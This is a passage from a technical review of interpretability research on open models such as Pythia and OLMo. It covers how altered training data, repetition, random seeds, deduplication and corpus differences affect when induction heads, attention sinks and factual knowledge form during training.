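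All four models were on their second pass through the corpus when the altered text was introduced, so they had already been trained on the same documents with the original pronouns. The learning rate had also fallen to between a tenth and a fifth of its peak. The experiment therefore shows that altered text could change these models' behaviour late in training, but showing how the bias arose would require altering the text from the start.

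### Inserting invented facts

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) added new passages to the training data. GPT-4 wrote the passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Because these facts could not have been in the earlier training data, the researchers knew exactly how often the model had been trained on each one. They resumed training OLMo 1B and 7B from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens and put the passages into the normal batches. Some passages appeared once, some ten times at intervals of 100 steps, and some ten times in different wordings.

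After every step, the researchers measured the log-probability of a key phrase in three kinds of test sentence: an exact copy from the passage, a paraphrase, and a sentence that required combining several statements. Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability rose within a few dozen steps and then fell. The rise was delayed because the optimiser spreads the influence of one batch over many updates. It was largest for exact copies and smallest for combined statements. Ten identical copies produced a larger rise than ten paraphrases, but the gain also faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the probabilities were similar.

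The 7B model learned more than the 1B model each time a fact appeared in training. Later checkpoints learned no more each time than earlier ones, even with the same learning rate for all of them. This is evidence against the idea that models get better at absorbing facts as training goes on. More training may help mainly because it repeats each fact more often.

The forgetting also bears on the claim that a model needs to see a pair of terms a certain number of times. Merullo and colleagues found that the total count seemed to matter for linear maps, whatever the rate. But in Chang and colleagues' experiment, part of each gain disappears before the next reading, so spacing should matter too. They repeated each fact every 100 steps, which would come to about 4,800 appearances over 2 trillion tokens. Merullo and colleagues estimated a threshold of roughly 1,000 for OLMo 7B. A fact at that threshold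 would appear only about once every 480 steps, with much longer to fade in between.

### What a faithful resumption needs

Resuming a run is harder than loading the weights and continuing. To keep everything but the altered text the same, a researcher needs:

- **The optimiser state.** Adam, the optimiser used for Pythia, keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and their squares. If these start again from zero, the first updates will be the wrong size whatever the text.
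- **The learning-rate schedule.** The run has to continue from the right point on the original curve. A new warm-up would itself change the model.
- **The random state.** This matters less for Pythia than for many models because Pythia uses no dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training.
- **The position in the data.** The next batch has to be the one that originally followed the checkpoint. An error here changes the text in a way nobody intended.
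- **An unaltered control run.** This resumes from the same checkpoint with the original text, on the same hardware and software as the altered run.

A control run, which resumes training on the unaltered text, measures how much a model changes just from being resumed on other machines. It is the easiest item to skip because the original model already seems to provide a comparison, and Biderman and colleagues compared their altered models with the originals. The change from resuming is slight and probably makes little difference to an effect as large as the one on WinoBias at 6.9B, but it could account for all of a small shift in one attention head.

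Optimiser states are reportedly available for Olmicro and for many but not all Pythia steps. Chang and colleagues chose OLMo partly because Ai2 had released its optimiser states by 2024.

Resuming training from a saved checkpoint can only test changes made after that checkpoint. In most OLMo releases, the first checkpoint comes too late to test what makes induction heads form, so that test requires training a model from scratch.

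### How much repetition do induction heads need?

Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text to find out how much repetition it takes to produce induction heads. Each model had two layers and about 50M parameters and read sequences of 64 tokens. The researchers generated the text from the frequencies of word pairs in real web pages, while controlling two quantities:

- Frequency, *P_A*, is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token in the sequence, as the second "Marta" does in "Marta Oliveira ... Marta".
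- Reliability, *P_B*, is how often the same token follows as before, in this case "Oliveira".

They combined ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 with six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, and recorded the best prefix-matching score of any head at the end of training. A fitted formula summarises the results:

score = σ(4.299 × (0.472 ln *P_A* + 1.251 ln *P_B* + 2.322)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The score is 0.5 when the part inside the inner brackets is zero, which gives the boundary

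*P_B* = 0.156 *P_A*^−0.378.

The boundary is at a reliability of 0.89 when 1% of tokens are repeats, 0.37 when 10% are, and 0.16 when 90% are.

The boundary is approximate. At a frequency of 0.1, it falls at a reliability of 0.37, but heads had already formed in the model with a reliability of 0.3. This is partly because the boundary marks a score of 0.5, and a head can be recognisable well below that. The formula predicts a score of 0.24 for this model. The grid has no reliabilities between 0.2 and 0.3, so the real change at this frequency happens between those values.

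Reliability matters more than frequency. A text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3 has the same share of repeated pairs as one with the values reversed, 3% of tokens. Heads formed only with the first text, and the formula predicts a score of about 0.01 for the second. This makes sense, because a model that copies what followed a word last time will be wrong 90% of the time if the reliability is only 0.1. Counting repeated pairs in a corpus is therefore not enough to predict whether heads will form.

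The boundary also moves when other properties of the text change. Aoyama and colleagues generated text from nine artificial languages. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed in only one. That language had a few very common words and many rare ones, as real languages do, and its words fell into categories. When each word was independent of the one before it, no head reached a high prefix-matching score even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, although other measures showed some copying. The researchers also selected subsets of real web text by how many passages contained a repeated pair. With repeats in only 30% of passages, no induction heads formed within a billion tokens.

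These experiments show that repetition can determine whether induction heads form in small models, but their numerical results can't be applied directly to Pythia, which trains on sequences of 2,048 tokens rather than 64. A word has far more chances to recur in a longer sequence, and the same word may be less likely to follow it each time. A researcher could measure how often words recur in Pythia's batches and how often the same word follows them, but would need a new grid of experiments with longer sequences to interpret the measurements.

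### Tracing induction heads to particular examples

Chen and colleagues started from the other end, by asking which sequences in Pythia's real training data help an induction head to form. They gave each sequence *z* an influence score:

influence(*z*) = −∇*L*(*z*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*f*.

Here *f* measures how strongly the head promotes the right token on repeated random text, and *L*(*z*) is the model's loss on the sequence. The gradient ∇ is with respect to the head's weights, and *H* describes how the loss curves around the current weights. A high score predicts that giving the sequence more weight in training would strengthen the head.

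Lesci and colleagues point out that the mathematics behind influence functions assumes a model that has finished learning, so they rejected the method for studying earlier checkpoints. Chen and colleagues applied it while the model was changing fastest, when that assumption fails. Their scores are best treated as guesses, and the evidence comes from the retraining they did to test them.

For Pythia 14M, they scored all 1,024,000 sequences from steps 1,000 to 1,999 and picked the 100,000 with the highest scores. They then retrained the model, either without updating its weights on those sequences or with extra copies of them, about 98 batches' worth, added from step 900. They did similar experiments with the 31M, 70M and 160M models. Removing the chosen sequences delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random sequences had little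 effect.

The most influential sequences were full of repetition. They included XML files, LaTeX, computer code, database rows and strings of nonsense such as "AczgAczgAczg". But repetition alone did not explain the result. A comparison set with the same repeated pairs and triplets of tokens, drawn from similar sources, sped up the heads' formation less than the sequences chosen by influence.

With the chosen sequences removed, the heads eventually reached about the same strength as before. The sequences therefore affect how fast the heads form, but the rest of the text is enough to produce them, and Chen and colleagues overstate their result when they call the sequences necessary. Influential sequences were also spread evenly over the training steps examined, so no unusual stretch of text triggered the change. Heads kept strengthening even when a random 95% of sequences were left out for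 part of the critical period. This fits with the grid experiments, because removing text at random leaves the frequency and reliability of repeats unchanged.

The token-loss difference also grew when Chen and colleagues strengthened the induction heads and shrank when they weakened them. They describe this as direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. A simpler possibility is that removing repetitive text gives every part of the model less training in using repetition, which could weaken the heads and shrink the difference without one causing the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible. Their result also concerns the token-loss difference, not few-shot accuracy, which partly survived much heavier suppression of copying in Şahin and colleagues' experiments.

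### How far to trust a traced example

A claim about the influence of a type of text, such as XML, is safer than a claim about one file. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of calculating influence by retraining small models on controlled subsets of data. The examples with high scores were relevant on average, but did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact under study. According to *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025), the same example can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. Chen and colleagues got nearly the same top-ranked sequences when they varied the random seed of their procedure. This is evidence that the procedure is stable, but weaker evidence that the ranking would hold for other training runs.

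Tracing influence without retraining on altered data gives even weaker evidence of a cause. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* reports that repeated sequences began to influence one another in a retrained Pythia 14M just after its induction scores started to rise. The two changes happened close together, but nobody altered the data to test whether one depended on the other. Chen and colleagues also traced heads in OLMo 2 1B and 7B to training sequences, and the top-ranked ones included alphabetical word lists and monthly tables. They did not retrain either model, so these sequences are only candidate causes.

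Small models are also a limited guide to larger ones. In the 14M model, an intervention moved all the induction heads in roughly the same direction. In the 160M model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 while the scores of others rose to compensate. An experiment on a small model may therefore predict how a larger model's ability to copy will respond, but not which head will change.

### Retraining the start of a large model

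If something develops early in training, researchers can test its cause by retraining a model of the original size on changed data and stopping early. Induction heads in Pythia, for example, are well established by step 3,000, only 2% of the way through training. Based on the computing times that Biderman and colleagues published, training the 1.4B model that far takes about 150 hours on one A100 GPU, and the 6.9B model takes about 700. For comparison, Chen and colleagues used about 800 GPU-hours for all their experiments on small models.

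A researcher could start two copies of Pythia 1.4B from the public step-0 weights, then train one on the original batches and the other on the same batches with the most repetitive text removed. If the first copy matches the public checkpoints, the second is a good estimate of what the original model would have become without that text. An experiment on a 14M model can't provide this estimate for the 1.4B model.

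Changes that appear later in training take more compute to test. Function-vector heads become detectable in Pythia at around step 16,000, and training one copy of the 1.4B model to that point takes about 800 GPU-hours. Resuming from step 10,000 would cut this to about 300, if the optimiser state for that step is available.

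## Repeating a result across seeds, corpora and model families

Even a careful retraining experiment on Pythia 1.4B starts from one set of initial weights and follows one order of text. The public checkpoints have the same limit. The 154 checkpoints in a run record a single training history in detail, but they don't show how much the results would differ with other initial weights or another order of text.

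Statistics calculated across checkpoints can hide variation between seeds. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) fitted a line to one measure of performance over the 154 checkpoints of Pythia 14M and got a slope of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.001. That standard error is calculated as if every checkpoint were an independent observation. It doesn't estimate how much the slope would change with another seed.

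Other Pythia sizes are only partly independent repeats, because all the standard models train on the same batches in the same order.

A simple formula shows how much a few more runs help. If an event occurs in all of *n* independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the share of runs in which it would fail to occur is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If every run tested shows a result, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of similar runs that lack it is 95% after one run, 63% after three and 26% after ten. Accuracy on indirect objects fell below chance in all nine extra runs that Dahiya and Blondin tested, but by the same calculation up to 28% of such runs could still lack the dip.

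### Nine more seeds at five sizes

Most of the public repeats come from the PolyPythias project. EleutherAI trained nine more runs at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), for a total of 45 runs and about 7,000 checkpoints. All the runs use the standard Pile and the original settings.

Each new seed changes the initial weights and the data order together. The training library shuffles documents before packing them, so a new seed also changes which documents share a sequence. If a head forms in a different layer under seed 5, either the initial weights or the order and packing of the documents could be the reason.

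*Pythia: what the released paths let us see* states that the public seed runs can't separate the effects of data order from those of initial weights. That is true of the 45 runs in EleutherAI's study, but Dahiya and Blondin describe their nine 160M runs as differing in seed, data order or initial weights, so some public runs apparently change only one of these. For OLMo 2, the parallel stage 2 runs isolate data order, but they cover at most the last few percent of training.

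EleutherAI tested accuracy, internal representations and weight statistics, but no circuits. Average accuracy was much the same from seed to seed, while individual answers were not. To compare two models' answers to multiple-choice questions, EleutherAI used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

By step 10,000, κ between a new seed and the original run had settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5%. Two models with almost equal accuracy can therefore disagree on more than a third of the questions. Agreement was higher at step 1,000, with a κ of about 0.7, but EleutherAI suspects this was because the models all started from the same wrong answers.

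EleutherAI also trained probes to read seven kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech and topics, from the models' activations. Probe scores started to rise around step 1,000 and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99.

The probes' directions changed most around step 2,000 and then more and more slowly, roughly in line with the learning rate. All 50 runs share one learning-rate schedule, so their agreement can't show whether this timing depends on the schedule or on the amount of training text. To find out, a researcher would have to change the schedule rather than add more seeds.

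EleutherAI divides this part of training into an "initial" learning phase from step 1,000 to 10,000 (2 to 21 billion tokens) and a "critical" one from step 10,000 to 100,000 (21 to 210 billion). A heading in the paper places most improvements in the critical phase, but the text below it places most learning in the initial phase. The measurements better fit the text, because probe scores had mostly levelled off by step 10,000 and accuracy then dropped at every model size except 410M.

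### Two unstable runs

Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, stood out. Their loss spiked, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size.

EleutherAI fitted a hidden Markov model to statistics such as the variance of the weights to see when the two unstable runs went wrong. The model sorts checkpoints into a small number of states. Ordinary runs passed through five states in order. The unstable runs departed from this sequence long before their accuracy dropped, and later returned to an earlier state.

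EleutherAI needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably, so the method gives little early warning. At 410M, the number of checkpoints spent in each state predicted final accuracy with an *R*² of 0.99, but with ten runs and four free counts, random numbers would give an *R*² of about 0.44 on average. The *R*² was only 0.41 for the 70M model and 0.03 for the 160M model, so the method probably detects failed runs and little else.

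The other eight 410M runs also varied in when they first changed state, averaging step 18,000 with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps. At 160M, the first change came at step 2,000 in every run. Two failures are too few to show that instability grows with size, but 410M, the largest size in the project, was the least repeatable. When averaging a circuit's curve over ten 410M seeds, it is better to plot seeds 3 and 4 separately.

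### The same date in different layers

Across seeds, attention heads vary less in when they develop than in where they appear in the model. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) scored previous-token heads in nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes from 14M to 410M parameters. Strong attention to the previous token typically appeared around training step 1,000. Larger models started to develop it slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

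The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that rise in the same window will correlate strongly, so these figures are mainly evidence that the window is the same. The heads' positions varied more. In the 14M model, the strongest heads were in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

Rivière and Trott used a different test and also found that timing was more consistent across seeds than location. They looked for heads that help a model distinguish two senses of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", by measuring attention from "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning. In all nine seeds of Pythia 14M, the largest change came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Because the informative word comes directly before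 "lamb" in these sentences, some of these heads may be the previous-token heads that Trott measured.

EleutherAI changed the text order and packing between seeds as well as the initial weights, so any of these could have caused the split. Rivière and Trott instead describe the seeds as trained on the same sequence of tokens, which would make the initial weights the natural explanation.

A head's number within its layer has no meaning across runs, because swapping two heads in one layer, along with all their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. "L4.H4" therefore identifies a head in one trained model, and researchers repeating a result in another model should look for any head that behaves the same way. Trott suggests that researchers state which property they expect to carry over: a head's function, its timing, its position, its connections to other components, or the geometry of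 its weights.

### Deduplication as a control

Changing the seed doesn't test whether a result depends on the corpus. The standard and deduplicated Pythia models were trained on different corpora with the same architecture, tokenizer, batch size and number of steps. If a circuit forms at the same time in both, near-duplicate documents probably don't determine when it forms. But both corpora are versions of the Pile, so agreement doesn't show that the result would hold on other text.

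Besides duplication, the two sets of models differ in the order of their training text. The deduplicated models also start a second pass through their data, but too late to affect a circuit that forms at step 1,000. The mix of documents differs too, because some sources contain more near-duplicates than others. Each size has only one deduplicated run, so any difference in their results could be due to chance.

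PolyPythias helps with the last problem by letting a researcher compare the deduplicated model with ten standard runs at sizes up to 410M. A single deduplicated run is still weak evidence, because even if the corpus made no difference, that run would have a 2 in 11 chance (18%) of forming the circuit earlier or later than all ten standard runs.

Using both corpora doesn't help if the sizes don't match, which is why Nicolini and colleagues could not compare timing across all their models.

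In comparisons between models of the same size, the effect of deduplication has differed by outcome. Biderman and colleagues found no clear effect on benchmark scores, while *Pythia: what the released paths let us see* reports that deduplication reduced the number of memorised sequences. Such a reduction would be expected when a model sees fewer copies of the same text.

Because of the mix-up in the 14M repository, Rivière and Trott's main 14M model probably trained on deduplicated text, while their nine seeds trained on the standard Pile. The main model's performance changed most at around steps 1,000 and 2,000, as it did in the seeds, so deduplication seems to have made little difference to the timing at that size.

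### Comparing Pythia with OLMo

Pythia and OLMo differ in much more than their training corpora. The table compares Pythia 1B with the similarly sized OLMo 1B, using details from Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024).

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | the Pile | Dolma 1.7 |
| Training tokens | 0.3T | 3.05T |
| Tokens per step | 2.1M | 2.1M |
| Longest context | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
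| Layers | 16 | 16 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 256 |
| End of training | same corpus throughout | higher-quality text, with the learning rate falling to zero |

Later OLMo models differ even more. OLMo 2's vocabulary is about twice the size of Pythia's, so a billion tokens represents a different amount of text in each. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues note that OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 also normalise queries and keys before computing attention. That could change the attention scores that researchers use to identify heads.

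These differences between Pythia and OLMo make agreement between them more informative. If induction heads form before most attention sinks in both families, this order can't depend on the Pile, a 2,048-token context or having eight heads per layer. A disagreement is much harder to interpret because any one of the differences, or several together, could have caused it.

### A worked case: did the corpus change the attention sinks?

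Xu's study of attention sinks shows how comparing model families can go wrong. The share of heads that were sinks rose steeply in OLMo 1B, ending at 81%, and gradually in Pythia 1B, ending at 58%. Xu describes OLMo 1B and OLMoE as both trained on the web corpus DCLM, and so attributes the difference between Pythia and OLMo to the corpus and the difference between OLMo and OLMoE to the architecture.

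Ai2's model card for OLMo 1B gives a different corpus, Dolma 1.7, and doesn't mention DCLM. Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B* describes Dolma 1.7 as a 2.3-trillion-token collection with more diverse sources and more precise web filtering than before. Merullo and colleagues studied the same release of OLMo 1B and counted terms in training batches they reconstructed from Dolma. OLMoE has a separate published data mix, so OLMo and OLMoE don't share a corpus either.

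Both of Xu's causal explanations are therefore unsupported. The one about Pythia and OLMo would be weak even if the corpus label were right, because the two models also differ in their number of heads, context length and training schedule. Xu acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that corpus and architecture vary together.

Comparing OLMo with OLMoE, Xu argues that the mixture-of-experts design made the rise smoother and lowered the final share of sinks. But the models were also trained on different corpora, and OLMoE trains on twice as many tokens per step. Xu puts the reduction at about 10 percentage points, but the paper's own figures, 80.9% and 75.8%, differ by about 5.

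Findings within a single model still hold, whichever corpus it was trained on. For example, at 117 billion tokens, 9 of the 16 heads in OLMo's layer 4 were sinks, compared with none in layer 2. The findings about the order in which induction heads and sinks formed in OLMo, and about the turnover among induction heads, also hold.

The correction strengthens the results that hold in all three models, such as the absence of sinks in the first two layers, because they now cover three data mixes instead of two. Each model still had only one run. Xu mentions that the heads carrying out the same task varied across six seeds of a 51M model, so the heads in the 1B models would probably differ in another run.

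A better test of the corpus would be to train Pythia 410M on Dolma with Pythia's own tokenizer, batch size and schedule, then compare it with the public seeds. This assumes that models of that size develop sinks, which a researcher could check first. Three new runs would be much better than one. If the corpus made no difference, all three would fall above all ten public runs or below all ten less than 1% of the time.

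### Word learning in four model families

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues compared an unusually wide range of models: six sizes of Pythia, five seeds of a small GPT-2, OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B. They tested about 30 pairs of word forms by comparing the probabilities a model gives to sentences such as "I love books." and "I love book." Without the full stop, "book" could be the start of a longer phrase.

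They conclude that models learn word forms before word meanings. In Pythia, the preference for correct forms began by about 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. To track meanings, they compared each word's vector with its vector at the final checkpoint. This similarity started to rise after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. They saw the same order in Olmo 3, where the preference for correct forms levelled off at 10 to 100 billion tokens and the vector similarity at 2 trillion.

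The order is therefore not peculiar to Pythia, but a flaw in the measurement would affect every model family. Similarity to the final checkpoint must be highest at the end of training, however long training lasts. It levelled off about a third of the way through pretraining in both Pythia and Olmo 3, although Olmo 3 had by then been trained on about 20 times as much text. The measure may therefore reflect progress through the run, and the falling learning rate, more than how much text a model needs to learn a meaning.

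The study also illustrates how seeds can affect a comparison of model sizes. For the prompt "Smiles indicate", the 410M, 1B and 12B Pythia models ranked "happiness" above "happy", but the 6.9B model did not. The researchers call this U-shaped learning and suggest that medium-sized models learn more of the informal associations in web text. Chance is a simpler explanation, since the result comes from one prompt and one run per size. Three of the study's five GPT-2 seeds failed a verb test that the other two passed.

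The researchers asked models to pick three very different words from a list of ten. On one list, Olmo 3 gave the most varied trio a higher probability as training went on, while Pythia 70M and 12B did not. They attribute the difference to Olmo 3's training on 19 times as many tokens, but its corpus and architecture also differ from Pythia's. Across 16 lists, neither family favoured varied trios by much.

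Olmo 3's own checkpoints would provide a cleaner test. At step 64,000, the model had been trained on about 270 billion tokens, nearly as many as a finished Pythia model. If it did no better than Pythia on the list at that point and improved only later, the extra training would be a more plausible cause.

### Do these results apply to larger closed models?

Outsiders can't repeat these tests on models whose developers keep the checkpoints private, so they have to use judgement to decide whether findings from open models with 1B to 32B parameters apply to those models.

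There is most reason to expect a result to carry over to other models when it concerns a simple mechanism that helps with next-token prediction. Trott argues that induction heads are good candidates because they work directly on tokens and have an obvious use in any language model. Olsson and colleagues found them in private models of up to 13B parameters. Trott also found that the curves for previous-token heads were more alike among larger models. This fits the "Platonic representation hypothesis" that larger models trained on more data will represent things in increasingly similar ways. Trott's largest model had only 410M parameters, though, so applying the trend to a frontier model is a long extrapolation.

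Some results change with model size. In Pythia 14M, the heads that linked "lamb" to "marinated" were sensitive to the informative word's position and part of speech, while several heads in Pythia 410M were more flexible. Function-vector heads also matter more for few-shot accuracy as models grow, and the link between term frequency and arithmetic was mostly absent in small Pythia models. Someone who studied only the smallest models would have drawn the wrong conclusion in each case.

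The open models are also not a representative sample. Trott notes that most available models exist because of particular research or commercial interests. Closed models may differ from them in architecture, data and later training stages, and outsiders often don't know how. PolyPythias stops at 410M parameters, so most larger open models have no direct estimate of how much a result varies by chance.

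Trott argues that even if automated tools can soon find the circuits in each new model, researchers will still need to generalise, because they will need a theory of what makes models similar to make sense of all the results. To test developmental claims, the tools would also need checkpoints from early in training, which only the developer has.

Function and order seem more likely to carry over than layer numbers or dates in tokens. A date is most useful to the developer of a closed model as part of a formula, such as Aoyama and colleagues', which uses batch size and context length to predict when induction heads begin to form. The developer could test that prediction on its own early checkpoints and publish the result without releasing the model.
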